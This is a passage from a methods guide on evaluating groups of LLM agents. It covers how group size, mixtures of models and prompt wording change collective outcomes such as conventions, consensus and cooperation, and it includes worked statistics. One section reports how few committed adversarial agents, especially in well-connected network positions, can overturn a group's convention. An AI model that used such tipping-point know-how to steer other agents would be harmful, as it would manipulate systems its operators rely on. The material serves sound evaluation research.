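In a large group, chance differences in agents' early choices mostly cancel out. If fresh agents pick each word half the time, the share picking "African" typically differs from 50% by 29 percentage points in a group of three, 5 points in a group of 100 and 1.6 points in a group of 1,000. An early lead of 1.6 points rarely decides the outcome, which then depends on the drift, the average change in the shares per round that results from how agents respond to their memories. Agents respond the same way at every group size because each remembers only its last five meetings. Even a weak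 drift can therefore decide the outcome once the group is large enough.

The voting column follows the same arithmetic, which is why it fits fairly well. But the agents do not vote, and the 60% was chosen to make the column fit. A fresh GPT-4o instance is almost exactly neutral between these words, so an evaluator could not have found the 60% by questioning a single instance.

Group size also affects how groups reach agreement. Flint and colleagues found that small groups agree within a few rounds and may settle on either word. In medium-sized groups, some runs reach agreement quickly while others stay mixed for a long time. In large groups, nearly all runs take about the same time, which grows with the logarithm of the group size N.

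The 100% in the table applies to groups that start with empty memories. According to the stability calculations in Flint and colleagues' preprint, full agreement on "White" is also stable for GPT-4o in very large groups. A group of 1,000 in which almost every member started out using "White" would be expected to keep it.

### Thresholds, a late reversal and groups that never agree

For every model and word pair, all the runs that reached agreement ended on the same word once the group was above a certain size. This threshold was as low as two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for QwQ-32B with "Black" and "White".

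The exact threshold depends partly on the number of runs. If the vote in the table is a good guide to GPT-4o, "White" wins fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs in groups of about 230 or more, and fewer than 1 in 100,000 in groups of about 440 or more. An experimenter who did more runs would see "White" win in larger groups and report a higher threshold. Reporting that all 1,000 runs went one way is clearer than reporting a threshold. That result puts the true rate of the other outcome below about 0.3%.

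Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appears only in groups of six or more. An evaluator who tested only pairs and groups of four would have concluded that groups share their members' preference, which is false for every larger group tested. The outcome is also hardest to predict near the size where the preference flips, so adding members does not always make a group more predictable.

Some large groups never agree. Beyond a certain size, larger Llama groups agreed less often on the word pairs "old" and "young" and "less" and "more". In the large-group calculation for "less" and "more", full agreement on either word is unstable, so a group that comes close to it moves away again, and extra time would not help. Small QwQ-32B groups also failed to agree on "husband" or "wife" in a few runs, but large ones always agreed.

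These cases affect what the collective propensity θ means. As Llama groups get larger, the share of agreeing groups that settle on the favoured word rises, but the share of all groups that settle on it can fall because fewer groups agree. An evaluator should report both shares.

Flint and colleagues also tested a version in which agents gave short reasons for their choices instead of exchanging single words. Groups of neutral agents again developed a preference that grew with group size. Flint and colleagues have not yet established whether reversals occur in this version.

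### Groups in which every agent sees everyone

A different experiment seems to give the opposite result, with large groups failing to agree where small ones succeed. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave each agent one of two meaningless opinions, starting from an even split. At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw a list of all the other agents and their opinions, then chose which opinion to support. Agents had no memory and earned no points. The program randomly swapped the names of the two opinions to cancel out any preference for one name.

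They described each model by the probability P that an agent picks the first opinion. If m is the share of agents holding that opinion minus the share holding the other, then

P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)]

where β, the *majority force*, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. Suppose 60% of the group holds the first opinion, so m is 0.2. With β = 2, an updating agent picks that opinion 69% of the time, and the majority grows. With β = 0.5, the agent picks it only 55% of the time, and the majority shrinks. The dividing line is β = 1.

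For most of the models, β fell as the group grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimated the critical size, above which agreement becomes practically unattainable, at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. They found no limit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 1,000 agents, the largest size they tried. The time to agree grows logarithmically with group size below the critical size and exponentially above it.

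These critical sizes refer to unanimity, which is harder to reach in a larger group even if β stays the same. With β = 2, an agent that sees everyone else agree still picks the other opinion 1.8% of the time, so a group of 50 would have about one dissenter at any moment and a group of 500 about nine. De Marzo and colleagues set the critical size where β equals half the natural logarithm of N, which is roughly where one dissenter is expected. By their formula, a GPT-4o group of 80 would still have about 99% of its agents on the same side. If Y were "at least 90% agree", the critical size would be larger.

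*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) repeated the measurement with six models and used the weaker criterion of β = 1, below which no lasting majority forms. This gave critical sizes of about 900 for GPT-4o and 1,600 for both GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B. Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's chat model showed no decline in β and so had no critical size. Itkin does not claim that the absolute values are accurate, partly because the method overestimates β in small groups.

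The decline in GPT-4o seems to come from how it handles long lists. It followed a 75% majority at every size, but followed narrow majorities less reliably as the list grew. The decline disappeared when Itkin added the number of supporters of each opinion to the prompt. But GPT-4o can apparently find the majority without these counts, since its performance did not decline with size when Itkin asked only which opinion was more common. De Marzo and colleagues had found much the same in a counting test, and concluded that the social wording of the task mattered. Both results fit the explanation that GPT-4o can count the opinions in a long list but does not do so reliably when asked only which one it wants to support.

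The two lines of work are compatible because group size changes different things in each. In the naming game, an agent's prompt contains at most five meetings, whether the group has ten members or a million. A larger group therefore reduces the role of chance but does not change how the agents respond. In the experiments with lists, a larger group also means a longer prompt, which can change how each agent responds. Swapping the names of the opinions in these experiments also removes the kind of preference that makes large naming-game groups predictable.

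### When larger groups contain new kinds of agents

Group size can also change which outcomes are common. In Pavlova and Tanaka's *Flag Game* (2026), each agent saw a small piece of a hidden national flag and exchanged guesses about the country in pairs. With GPT-4o, average accuracy rose with group size up to 16 agents, then fell. Small groups often agreed on the wrong country, while large ones tended to split between the right country and one with a similar flag.

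The paper's explanation is that some pieces clearly point to the right country, some point to a rival, and the rest are ambiguous. Agents with clear pieces rarely change their minds. In one setting of the paper's model, about 29% of pieces favour the right country and 16% favour the rival. In a group of four, there is a 25% chance that no agent has a piece favouring the right country. In a group of 16, that chance is below 1%, but there is still a 6% chance that no agent has a piece favouring the rival. A group of 64 almost certainly has both kinds of agent, and neither kind can convert the other.

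This explains the move from wrong agreement to lasting splits, but not the whole fall in accuracy. Pavlova and Tanaka also had to assume that agents with ambiguous pieces sometimes lean towards the rival. An experimenter who stopped at groups of 16 would have expected larger groups to do even better.

### Designing a size sweep

The thresholds in the naming game differ by a factor of 5,000, so test sizes should grow by a roughly constant factor, as in 3, 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000. Ten evenly spaced sizes from 100 to 1,000 would miss nearly all of the change in the GPT-4o example, where the share rises 26 points between 10 and 100 agents but only 2 points between 100 and 1,000.

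After a first pass with few runs, the experimenter can add group sizes where the curve bends or crosses 50%. If groups of four favour one word and groups of eight the other, sizes five, six and seven are worth testing. More of the remaining runs should go to sizes with mixed outcomes, because an estimate near 50% needs more runs for the same precision than one near 0% or 100%. If the rare outcome is harmful, sizes where it has not appeared also need more runs, because thirty runs without it are still consistent with a true rate of up to 10%.

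The time limit should be set in rounds per agent, so that it grows with the group. With a limit of 10,000 meetings in total, a group of ten would get 1,000 rounds but a group of 1,000 would get only ten, and might look unable to agree. Flint and colleagues set their limit in rounds per agent, and Pavlova and Tanaka also made the maximum length proportional to group size.

The rule for deciding when a group has agreed can also favour some sizes. Flint and colleagues counted a group as agreed when at least 98% of its last 3N meetings were matches. A group of three therefore needs nine matches out of nine, while a group of 1,000 can have 60 mismatches in 3,000 meetings. The unanimity rule in the experiments with lists is stricter for large groups. Either rule can be reasonable, but it is worth checking whether the curve keeps its shape under a different one.

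Runs that reach the time limit need a separate category. If 60 of 100 runs settle on A, 10 settle on B, and 30 are unresolved, the estimated probability of settling on A is 60%. Dropping the unresolved runs would raise the estimate to 86%, but that figure applies only to groups that agree. Continuing some of the unresolved runs for twice as long can help show whether they are slow or stuck.

### A worked budget

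Suppose an experimenter wants to test GPT-4o on "White" and "African" by calling the model for every choice, with a limit of 600,000 calls. If each run lasts 15 rounds, a group of N agents needs 15N meetings with two calls each, or 30N calls. The experimenter could do 20 runs with 1,000 agents, 200 runs with 100 agents, or 2,000 runs with 10 agents.

If all 20 runs with 1,000 agents ended on "African", the experimenter could conclude that the true rate at that size is above about 86%, but would learn nothing about smaller groups. The 2,000 runs with ten agents would give a precise estimate of 72% for that size, but would not show that the preference becomes nearly certain in larger groups.

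Giving five sizes the same number of runs is not much better. The budget covers 17 runs at each size, 87% of the calls go to the largest groups, and the estimate for groups of three has a margin of 23 points either way. A more useful division is:

| Agents | Calls per run | Runs | Total calls | Expected result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90 | 400 | 36,000 | 60% | 55–65% |
| 10 | 300 | 400 | 120,000 | 72% | 68–76% |
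| 30 | 900 | 200 | 180,000 | 86% | 81–91% |
| 100 | 3,000 | 48 | 144,000 | 47 of 48 | 89–100% |
| 1,000 | 30,000 | 4 | 120,000 | 4 of 4 | 40–100% |

The 86% comes from the voting calculation, and the other expected results come from Flint and colleagues. This design traces the rise well. The four largest runs provide little information about the rate by themselves, but they would probably reveal a complete change, such as groups that no longer agree. A company that plans to run 1,000 agents should spend more of the budget on runs at that size.

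The same trade-off between group size and number of runs appears in published work. De Marzo and colleagues averaged the time agents took to agree over five runs for most group sizes, but for GPT-4 Turbo they had three runs with 500 agents and only one with 1,000.

### Beyond the largest tested size

Extrapolating to larger groups is reasonable when agents receive the same kind and amount of information at every size, the mix of agents and starting conditions stay the same, and the curve has levelled off over a wide range of sizes, say a factor of ten. It is safer if a calculation for very large groups predicts the same level. The naming game meets these conditions for most word pairs once the group is above its threshold. It would be surprising if GPT-4o groups of 100,000 with empty memories settled on "White".

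A curve that is still changing is a much weaker basis for predicting results in larger groups. A straight line through GPT-4o's results for three and ten agents, with size on a logarithmic scale, predicts 95% for groups of 100, close to the true 98%. But it predicts an impossible 118% for groups of 1,000. For Llama with "straight" and "gay", a trend from groups of up to five might or might not have predicted the reversal.

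Extrapolation is unsafe when the prompt gets longer with the group, since β can fall below 1 at an untested size. Itkin lists the critical size of three models as infinite, which assumes that their majority force will stay flat for lists of any length. Extrapolation is also unsafe when larger groups are likely to include rare kinds of agents, as in the flag experiment, or when the deployed group will start from a different state than the tested one. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, gave agents the same kind of lists, with opinions about real issues. On one issue, groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents that started evenly split always moved to the same opinion, but when 90% of the agents started with the other opinion, nearly every group kept it. In models of this kind, the time a group takes to escape such a state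 by chance grows exponentially with its size, so a small group may recover within the time limit while a large one does not.

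## Which mixtures of agents to test

Most of the groups described so far were copies of one model with one set of instructions. Companies often combine different models or give agents different instructions, and the number of possible mixtures grows quickly. With N places in the group and k kinds of agent, there are

C(N + k − 1, k − 1)

mixtures, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. (Imagine the agents standing in a row, sorted by kind, with k − 1 dividers between the kinds. Each mixture is one way of placing the dividers.) For 24 agents of three kinds, this gives C(26, 2) = 325 mixtures. For five kinds, it gives C(28, 4) = 20,475. At 40 runs per mixture, an experimenter would need 13,000 runs in the first case and 819,000 in the second.

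A coarse grid over shares requires testing far fewer mixtures. In steps of a quarter, three kinds of agent give only 15 mixtures: three with a single kind, nine with two kinds, and three with half of one kind and a quarter of each of the others. Five kinds give 70. The experimenter can then add points between neighbouring mixtures that had different outcomes. For example, if groups of 24 agree when six agents are of some kind but not when twelve are, the experimenter can try nine next.

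A grid like this can miss the effect of a single agent. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six agents 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every agent chose whether to put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool ended below 120, the agents risked losing everything they had kept. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite nearly always contributed 2 units each per round, which adds up to exactly 120, and they reached the target in all 60 games. When Qwen3-235B replaced one copy, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen tends to contribute 2 units for nine rounds and nothing in the last, which leaves the pool at 118. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 contributed slightly more than their share, so they could cover the shortfall.

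A group with an odd agent can fail even when that agent is good at the task. *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026) describes mixed groups in which two copies of the small model TinyLlama were replaced with two copies of Yi. Under three of the rules for choosing who interacts, the new groups sometimes agreed for a while but never ended in agreement, although Yi coordinates well with its own copies. With three seeds per condition, this is only a warning that single-model tests may miss such failures. Mixtures with one odd agent are worth adding to the grid. For k kinds of agent, there are k(k − 1) of these mixtures, or six for three kinds and 20 for five.

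Another way to test fewer mixtures is to combine at most two models at a time, as Huynh and colleagues did. Their five models could form 210 different six-agent groups. They tested the 50 groups that contain two models and the five that contain only one. This design cannot detect an effect that requires three different models.

Rules fitted to how agents respond to one another might eventually predict the behavior of untested mixtures. *Physics of Agents* (2026) fitted such rules to a group of 64 agents, half GPT-5.6 Sol and half DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and predicted the agents' next answers to new questions with a balanced accuracy of about 80%. But the rules were fitted and tested on the same group, with the same mix, so the result does not show that they would work for a different mix.

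### Selfish and collective strategies

A group of N agents of two kinds has only N + 1 possible mixtures, so an experimenter can cover the whole range even in large groups. Willis, Zhao and colleagues did this for groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026). They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to describe a strategy for a 20-round game and then write it as a program. They requested "Collective" strategies using words such as "altruistic" and "prosocial", and "Selfish" ones using words such as "opportunistic". Each model wrote 512 strategies of each type for each of three games, which made 9,216 across the three models.

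For each mixture, Willis and colleagues ran the game 200 times, each time drawing strategies at random, without replacement, from one model's two pools. In every round, each strategy program cooperated or defected, given only the number of others who had cooperated before. Welfare is the group's total payoff, rescaled so that 0% is the lowest total the game allows and 100% the highest.

The public goods game doubles all contributions and shares them equally among the players. A player therefore gets back at most half of each unit it contributes, although everyone earns more if all contribute than if nobody does. Welfare in Claude and GPT groups collapsed when around 40% of strategies were Collective, and GPT groups with a Selfish majority had close to the lowest possible welfare. Gemini groups did well even when every strategy was Selfish.

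In the collective-risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half of the group contributes, and further contributions are wasted. All three models did best with roughly equal numbers of Collective and Selfish strategies. Claude groups needed about 40% Collective strategies for high welfare, GPT groups about 45% and Gemini groups about 50%.

In the third game, agents harvest a resource that regrows. Gemini groups of four did well with any mixture, but in groups of 64 even an all-Collective group reached only 50% of the possible welfare. All-Collective groups of Claude and GPT did well at every size.

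The same label can mean different behaviour in different models. Willis and colleagues also ran every strategy against all possible histories of opponents' choices in a shorter game with four players. In the harvesting game, GPT's Collective strategies cooperated 67% of the time, Gemini's Collective strategies 33%, and Claude's Selfish strategies 28%. A report that calls a mix "half Collective" therefore needs to name the model too, and preferably give the measured behaviour.

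### When users copy what works

In a further experiment, Willis and colleagues let the mix change by imitation. They simulated 512 users, each with one of the three models and one of the two attitudes. In each generation the users' programs played at least four games in randomly formed groups. Each user then looked at one random other user and copied that user's model and attitude with probability

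1 / (1 + exp(−β × payoff gap))

where payoffs run from 0 to 1 and β sets how much they matter. With β = 1, a user copies someone with an equal payoff half of the time and someone whose payoff is 0.1 higher 52.5% of the time. A small amount of random change kept all the options in play. Over the last 100 of 2,000 generations, averaged over 100 runs, the results were:

| | Public goods | Collective risk | Harvesting |
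|---|---|---|---|
| Collective users, groups of 4 | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| Collective users, groups of 64 | 11% | 9% | 19% |
| Welfare, groups of 4 | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| Welfare, groups of 64 | 4% | 23% | 15% |

Chance alone would keep the Collective share at 50% on average, since three of the six options are Collective. In groups of 64, users drifted towards Selfish strategies in all three games. Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups protect cooperation because some happen to contain only Collective users, who then earn a lot and attract imitators. If half the users are Collective, one in 16 groups of four contains only Collective users, but a group of 64 almost never does.

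When Willis and colleagues changed β, the drift in large groups stayed in the same direction but changed in size. In groups of 64, between 23% and 36% of users were Collective with β = 0.25, depending on the game, compared with between 3% and 6% with β = 4.

Welfare did not always fall when more users adopted Selfish strategies. In the harvesting game with groups of four, raising β to 4 cut the share of Collective users to 12% but raised welfare to 94%. This happened because 87% of users ended up with Gemini's Selfish strategies, which manage the resource well in small groups.

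### What a fixed pool leaves uncertain

Drawing 200 groups from the same pool gives a precise picture of that pool, but a model asked again would write different strategies. Suppose the quantity of interest is a simple average over strategies, such as the share that cooperate in the first round. If the pool has M strategies, each group takes n of them, and the experimenter draws D groups, the variance of the estimate is

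s²/M + (1 − n/M) × s²/(n × D)

where s² is the variance between strategies. Extra draws shrink only the second term.

For example, suppose that 60% of the Collective strategies a model might write begin by cooperating. In a pool of 512 strategies, the share that do will typically differ from 60% by about 2.2 percentage points. An average over 200 groups of 256 drawn from the pool estimates the pool's own share to within about 0.15 points, because each group contains half the pool. An error bar that reflects only the drawing of groups would therefore be about 14 times too small for an estimate of the model's share. With groups of four, the two errors are similar (2.2 and 1.7 points).

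The formula does not give the exact error for welfare, because welfare depends on how strategies combine, but the pool limits the precision of welfare estimates in the same way. It also limits the precision of the imitation experiment, because all 100 runs used the same pools. The standard errors in that experiment, mostly one or two points, include random variation within the runs but not in what the models happened to write.

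One remedy is to draw a new pool of 512 strategies from the old one with replacement, form groups from it, and repeat. Writing a second pool from scratch is better, especially with different prompt words. Each Collective pool contained 128 strategies for each of four words, and in the harvesting game, prompts with the word "collective" produced strategies closer to the Selfish set than to the other Collective ones. This happened with all three models, so a different choice of four words could have changed the results.

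### Committed minorities

Sometimes the second kind of agent is an adversary. Flint Ashery and colleagues tested how many agents it takes to overturn a convention in the two-letter naming game. They filled every agent's memory with successful meetings on one letter, then introduced "committed" agents that always played the other letter. For most models, they defined the critical number as the smallest number of committed agents that flipped the group within 30 rounds.

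| Model | Agents | Runs | Needed to overturn M | Needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 3 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2.1%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 10 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 10 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Later papers take their range of 2% to 67% from these results. For comparison, experiments with people have found a threshold of about 25%. The figure for Llama 3.1 is zero because its groups abandon Q on their own, as described earlier.

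The 2% is the lowest threshold the experiment could find, because one agent in a group of 48 is 2.1%. Llama 3 groups without a committed agent kept their convention, so the threshold is above zero and at most 2.1%. It may also be a fixed number rather than a share, with one committed agent being enough in a group of any size, but only tests with larger groups could show this.

The lowest and highest values in the range also come from different set-ups. The Llama 3 agents remembered three meetings instead of five, and Flint Ashery and colleagues set the time limit for that model differently. With only three runs, the true probability of flipping could be as low as 37% even if all three flip.

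The rule for detecting a flip is unreliable when committed agents are such a small share of the group. It required 95% of recent meetings to be matches, but a lone committed agent takes part in only 2 out of 48 meetings, or 4.2%, so a group that ignored it would usually still be counted as flipped. Flint Ashery and colleagues also tracked how often agents chose the new letter, which distinguishes a real flip from a group that kept its old letter. A safer rule would specify which letter has to win.

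In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with simulated groups of 10,000 agents, using choice probabilities extracted from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B. When any agent could meet any other, the median share of agents needed to overturn the word a group prefers ranged from 17% for GPT-4o to 44% for QwQ. For the word it does not prefer, the median ranged from 0.2% for Llama to 26% for Phi-4. In network versions of the test, between 1 and 32 agents could overturn the less preferred word in six of nine Llama word pairs. That is at most 0.32% of the group, a share far too small to test with 48 agents.

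The position of the committed agents mattered as much as their number. On a network where a few agents have many contacts, the median share of committed agents needed was 3% when they held the best-connected positions, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they held the least-connected positions.

### Estimating a tipping point

Passaro and colleagues defined the tipping point as the smallest committed share that flips the group in at least half of runs. They found it by bisection. At each step, they tested the midpoint of the remaining range with 200 runs, then kept the lower half of the range if the group flipped in at least half of those runs and the upper half if not. They stopped when the range was no wider than one percentage point. From a starting range of 0 to 100%, this takes seven steps, or 1,400 runs.

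Bisection works well when the flip probability jumps from near 0 to near 1 within a narrow range, as we would expect in very large groups. In small groups it usually rises more gradually, and with few runs per step the search can turn the wrong way. It is then better to run several shares and fit a curve, such as

P(flip with c committed agents) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(c − c₅₀)))

where c₅₀ is the tipping point and b is the steepness. Suppose an experimenter does 40 runs at each of five numbers of committed agents in groups of 24, with these invented results:

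| Committed agents | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that flipped, out of 40 | 2 | 8 | 21 | 33 | 38 |

The best fit has b = 1.47 and c₅₀ = 4.95 agents (95% interval about 4.7 to 5.2), which puts the tipping point at 20.6% of the group (19.5% to 21.7%). With the same proportions but ten runs at each number instead of 40, the interval would be twice as wide.

The steepness is also worth reporting, because a group below its tipping point can still flip. In this example, three committed agents flip the group about 5% of the time. The fitted probability of a flip rises from 10% at about 3.5 committed agents to 90% at about 6.4.

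If no run flips with four agents and every run flips with five, the curve has no unique best fit. The experimenter can then report that the tipping point probably lies between four and five agents, and state how many runs were done with each number.

The report should also give the starting state. De Marzo and colleagues gradually raised and then lowered the number of stubborn agents in groups of Gemma 3 27B, and the group switched opinion at a different number on the way up than on the way down. In one test, they added 35 stubborn agents to 50 ordinary ones, and the group kept its new opinion after they were removed. An experimenter who tests one group at a series of shares will therefore get a different answer from one who starts a fresh group at each share. The denominator can also cause confusion. De Marzo and colleagues divide by the number of ordinary agents, so 35 stubborn agents count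 as 70%, although they make up 41% of all agents.

### Which mix to report

An evaluator often does not know which agents a system will interact with after release. An evaluator who tests many mixtures must still decide which result to put first.

A fixed reference mix makes results comparable across model families. *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used equal thirds of a large, a medium and a small model from the same family, usually with eight agents of each. Every agent began with its memory full of a meaningless label specific to its model, and then the agents exchanged labels in pairs. In all seven families tested, including GPT-5 and Claude 5, the group most often settled on the strongest model's label.

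But equal thirds may be unlike any real deployment, where one large model might direct many small ones. In the equation that Minegishi and colleagues fitted for Gemma 4, the pull of a label is its share of the group's output times the strength of the model that brought it. The strength is 3.44 for the largest model and 2.52 for the smallest. If those two models' labels are the only ones, their pulls balance when the largest model's label has a share of 2.52/(3.44 + 2.52), or 42%. In a group with one large model for every five small ones, the large model's label starts with a share of only 17%, so the equation predicts that the small model's label would usually win, though the experiments did not test such a mix.

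Averaging over plausible mixes suits someone responsible for many deployments, such as an insurer or a regulator, because it estimates how often the outcome will occur across all of them. The difficulty is choosing the weights. In the pool game of Huynh and colleagues, groups of six Gemini agents always succeeded, while groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent succeeded 37% of the time. If 80% of groups are all Gemini and the rest include one Qwen agent, the average success rate is 87%. If half the groups are of each kind, it is 68%. Neither average is the success rate of either kind of group. Someone with different weights can recalculate the average only if the evaluator publishes the result for each mix.

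A safety claim can use the worst result across mixtures, which avoids having to weight them. The evaluator still needs to limit which mixtures count, for example to those with at most 10% adversarial agents. A large enough share of adversaries can overturn almost any convention, so the worst result over all possible mixtures may be trivial. Picking the worst of many noisy estimates also exaggerates the risk. If 15 mixtures all have a true failure rate of 10% and the evaluator runs each one 40 times, the highest observed rate will be about 19% on average. Estimating that mixture's rate again from runs with new seeds removes this bias.

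Researchers can try to predict which mix users will end up deploying by working out which one selection favours. Testing that mix can reveal problems that a test of today's mix would miss, as the drift to Selfish strategies shows. But the predicted mix depends heavily on the selection process they assume. Huynh and colleagues calculated which of five models would spread if agents copied higher earners. When the whole population was a single group of six, selection favoured Qwen, because an agent that contributes less always earns more than others in the same group. At high risk, the groups selection produced reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for a model picked at random. With a population of 30, still playing in groups of six, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk, and Gemini contributes its full share.

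This is compatible with Willis and colleagues' finding that larger groups did worse. Willis and colleagues enlarged the groups that play together and kept the population at 512, while Huynh and colleagues enlarged the population and kept the groups at six. Huynh and colleagues also found that the favoured model could change when selection was weak or when they removed one of the candidates. A new model release could therefore change the predicted mix, even if the existing models stayed the same.

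When the mix of agents in deployment is unknown, it is probably most useful to test a fixed mix, for comparing systems, and the worst mix within a stated limit. Another laboratory can check both without having to agree on a forecast of who will use which systems.

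## How wording and organisation change the result

Framing and protocol are harder to vary systematically than group size or mix. Size and mix can be written as numbers, but nobody can list all the ways to word a prompt or organise a team. If an experimenter uses one version in every run, the result applies to that version, and other versions can give very different results.

### One status report in two layouts

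Ezaki and colleagues' server experiment includes a direct test of layout. Sixteen agents each had one job to finish within four rounds. The larger server was down for the first two rounds and then recovered. The status report was always two rounds old, so in the third round it still listed the larger server at zero. The software sent all requests to the smaller server for the first two rounds to give every group the same history. The 12 agents with unfinished jobs then chose for themselves.

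The report came in two layouts with the same capacity figures. The compact layout gave one observation time for both servers. The expanded layout gave each server its own observation time, labelled the figures as delayed, repeated them in a second field and added an empty list of confirmations. The instructions varied too. Some agents got only the basic rules, some also got a 73-word reminder of those rules, and some got a 69-word description of how the larger server might recover. With 12 groups per combination, these shares of agents tried the larger server:

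| Instructions | GPT-6 Luna, compact | GPT-6 Luna, expanded | Claude Haiku 5.5, compact | Claude Haiku 5.5, expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rules | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With reminder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With recovery description | 0.7% | 58.3% | 1.4% | 99.3% |

An evaluator who used only the compact layout would report that Haiku agents almost never try a recovered server, even when they know it may have recovered. With the expanded layout, the same evaluator would report that agents with this knowledge nearly always try it. Changing one thing at a time would not have revealed this difference, because starting from the basic rules and the compact layout, switching to the expanded layout alone has no effect and adding the recovery description alone has almost none.

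In a later round of data collection, Ezaki and colleagues added parts of the expanded layout to the compact one separately, keeping the recovery description:

| Layout | Luna agents trying the larger server | Haiku agents trying the larger server |
|---|---|---|
| Compact | 0% | 4.9% |
| Compact, with separate observation times | 91.7% | 75.7% |
| Compact, with a second copy of the figures | 5.6% | 43.1% |
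| Compact, with an empty list of confirmations | 5.6% | 58.3% |
| Expanded | 41.0% | 100% |

The effects do not add up. Separate observation times took Luna from 0% to 92%, but the full layout, which also has separate times, took it only to 41%. (The version with separate times also changed one sentence of the instructions to match.)

Agents that tried the larger server more often did not always finish more work, because of the crowding described earlier. Haiku agents completed 7.75 jobs in that round with the empty list but only six with the expanded layout.

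The layout had opposite effects on the two models when agents made all their own choices from the first round. With the recovery description and no information about other agents' requests, Luna missed 56% of deadlines with the compact layout and 15% with the expanded one, while Haiku missed 24% and 40%. With the expanded layout, Haiku agents tried the larger server sooner, but nearly all of those with unfinished jobs chose the smaller server in the last round.

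### Wording effects in other tasks

Such effects also occur outside servers. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) placed agents on a circle and let each one step forward, stay or step back after reading where the others stood. Every GPT population synchronised at both positive interaction strengths tested when the prompt summarised the others' positions in numbers, but none did when it showed them as a histogram. Claude populations showed the reverse pattern at the stronger setting.

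The description of the agents can matter as much. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) had two agents with matching strategic personas play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Cooperation was 98.2% when the personas were written in a plain format and 23.0% when they were written in a descriptive one, a difference of 75 points (95% interval 62 to 88). In a simulated social network, the persona format significantly changed how much agents clustered with like-minded ones in two of four models. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) used the same two kinds of simulation and also found that the size of these effects depends on the model. Checking a wording with one model therefore can't establish that it is harmless for another.

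Changing the wording of a prompt can change the group outcome even when the general pattern stays the same. De Marzo and colleagues gave agents five different introductions to the same list of opinions. Agents followed the majority along the same kind of S-shaped curve under all five, but how strongly they followed it varied. On some issues, the difference was large enough that one introduction could put a group in the range where either opinion is stable and another could put it outside that range.

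In *MAEBE*, Erisken, Gothard and colleagues (2025) compared how framing affects single models and groups. They used six models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, and had them rate their agreement with 90 moral statements from 1 to 7. Each statement also had a reversed version. For example, one statement is that it is right to cause extreme pain in an experiment that guarantees a painkiller for millions, and its reversed version is that it is right to let the millions suffer instead. They reversed the scale as well, so a model with a settled view should give about the same number both times.

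After the reversal, most models' scores on statements about harming some people to help others shifted a lot, in some cases across the neutral point. Llama's scores on these statements stayed nearly constant, but its scores on statements about helping everyone equally shifted a lot. The reversal also affected the scores of groups of six agents, which discussed each statement for four rounds. Single models received the same prompt as group members, including the claim that they belonged to a group, so the prompt cannot explain the differences between single models and groups.

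Part of the shift may be legitimate, because some of the reversed statements are not true opposites. In one original statement, the duty in a survival situation is to share food equally with a stranger. In the reversed version, the duty is to put your own supply first. Someone who thinks that neither is a duty disagrees with both, which scores 2 on the original scale and 6 on the reversed one, so they appear to have changed sides even though their answers are consistent.

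Erisken and colleagues also chose their prompt so that most groups would reach a single answer by the fourth round. That choice therefore partly determined how often their groups agreed.

### The PIMMUR critique

If wording can move results this far, published group effects may come from the researchers' prompts. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) makes this case for simulations of human society. It proposes six conditions, whose initials form the name, and applies them to 576 studies from 350 papers:

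| Condition | What it requires | Studies that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, values, personality or role | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to one another, not to figures that the researcher made up | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents carry information from round to round | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | The prompt does not push agents towards the expected result | 46.7% |
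| Unawareness | Agents cannot work out what the experiment is about | 37.7% |
| Realism | The study compares its results with data about people, not only with a theory | 36.1% |

At least 91% of the studies failed one or more conditions, and only 14 met all six. (The percentages in the table leave out studies that did not report enough to judge.)

The figure for minimal control is uncertain because it relies on the judgments of six language models, which varied widely. GPT-5.6 Terra classified 28% of the studies as free of steering, while Gemini 3.7 Flash classified 73% that way. On a sample of 33 simulations, the models' agreement with human judges ranged from 0.24 to 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

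*The PIMMUR Principles* also repeated five experiments with the suspected flaws removed:

- In a study of fake news, the prompt told agents to show confirmation bias. Without that line, the share of agents who believed the news fell from 56% to 33%.
- In a study of friendship and enmity, agents saw a full list of who liked whom. When they had to infer this from conversation, the share of groups in a pattern that theory calls balanced fell from 61% to 34%.
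- In a game of passing on a message, the prompt asked for accuracy. Without that request, the meaning drifted faster.
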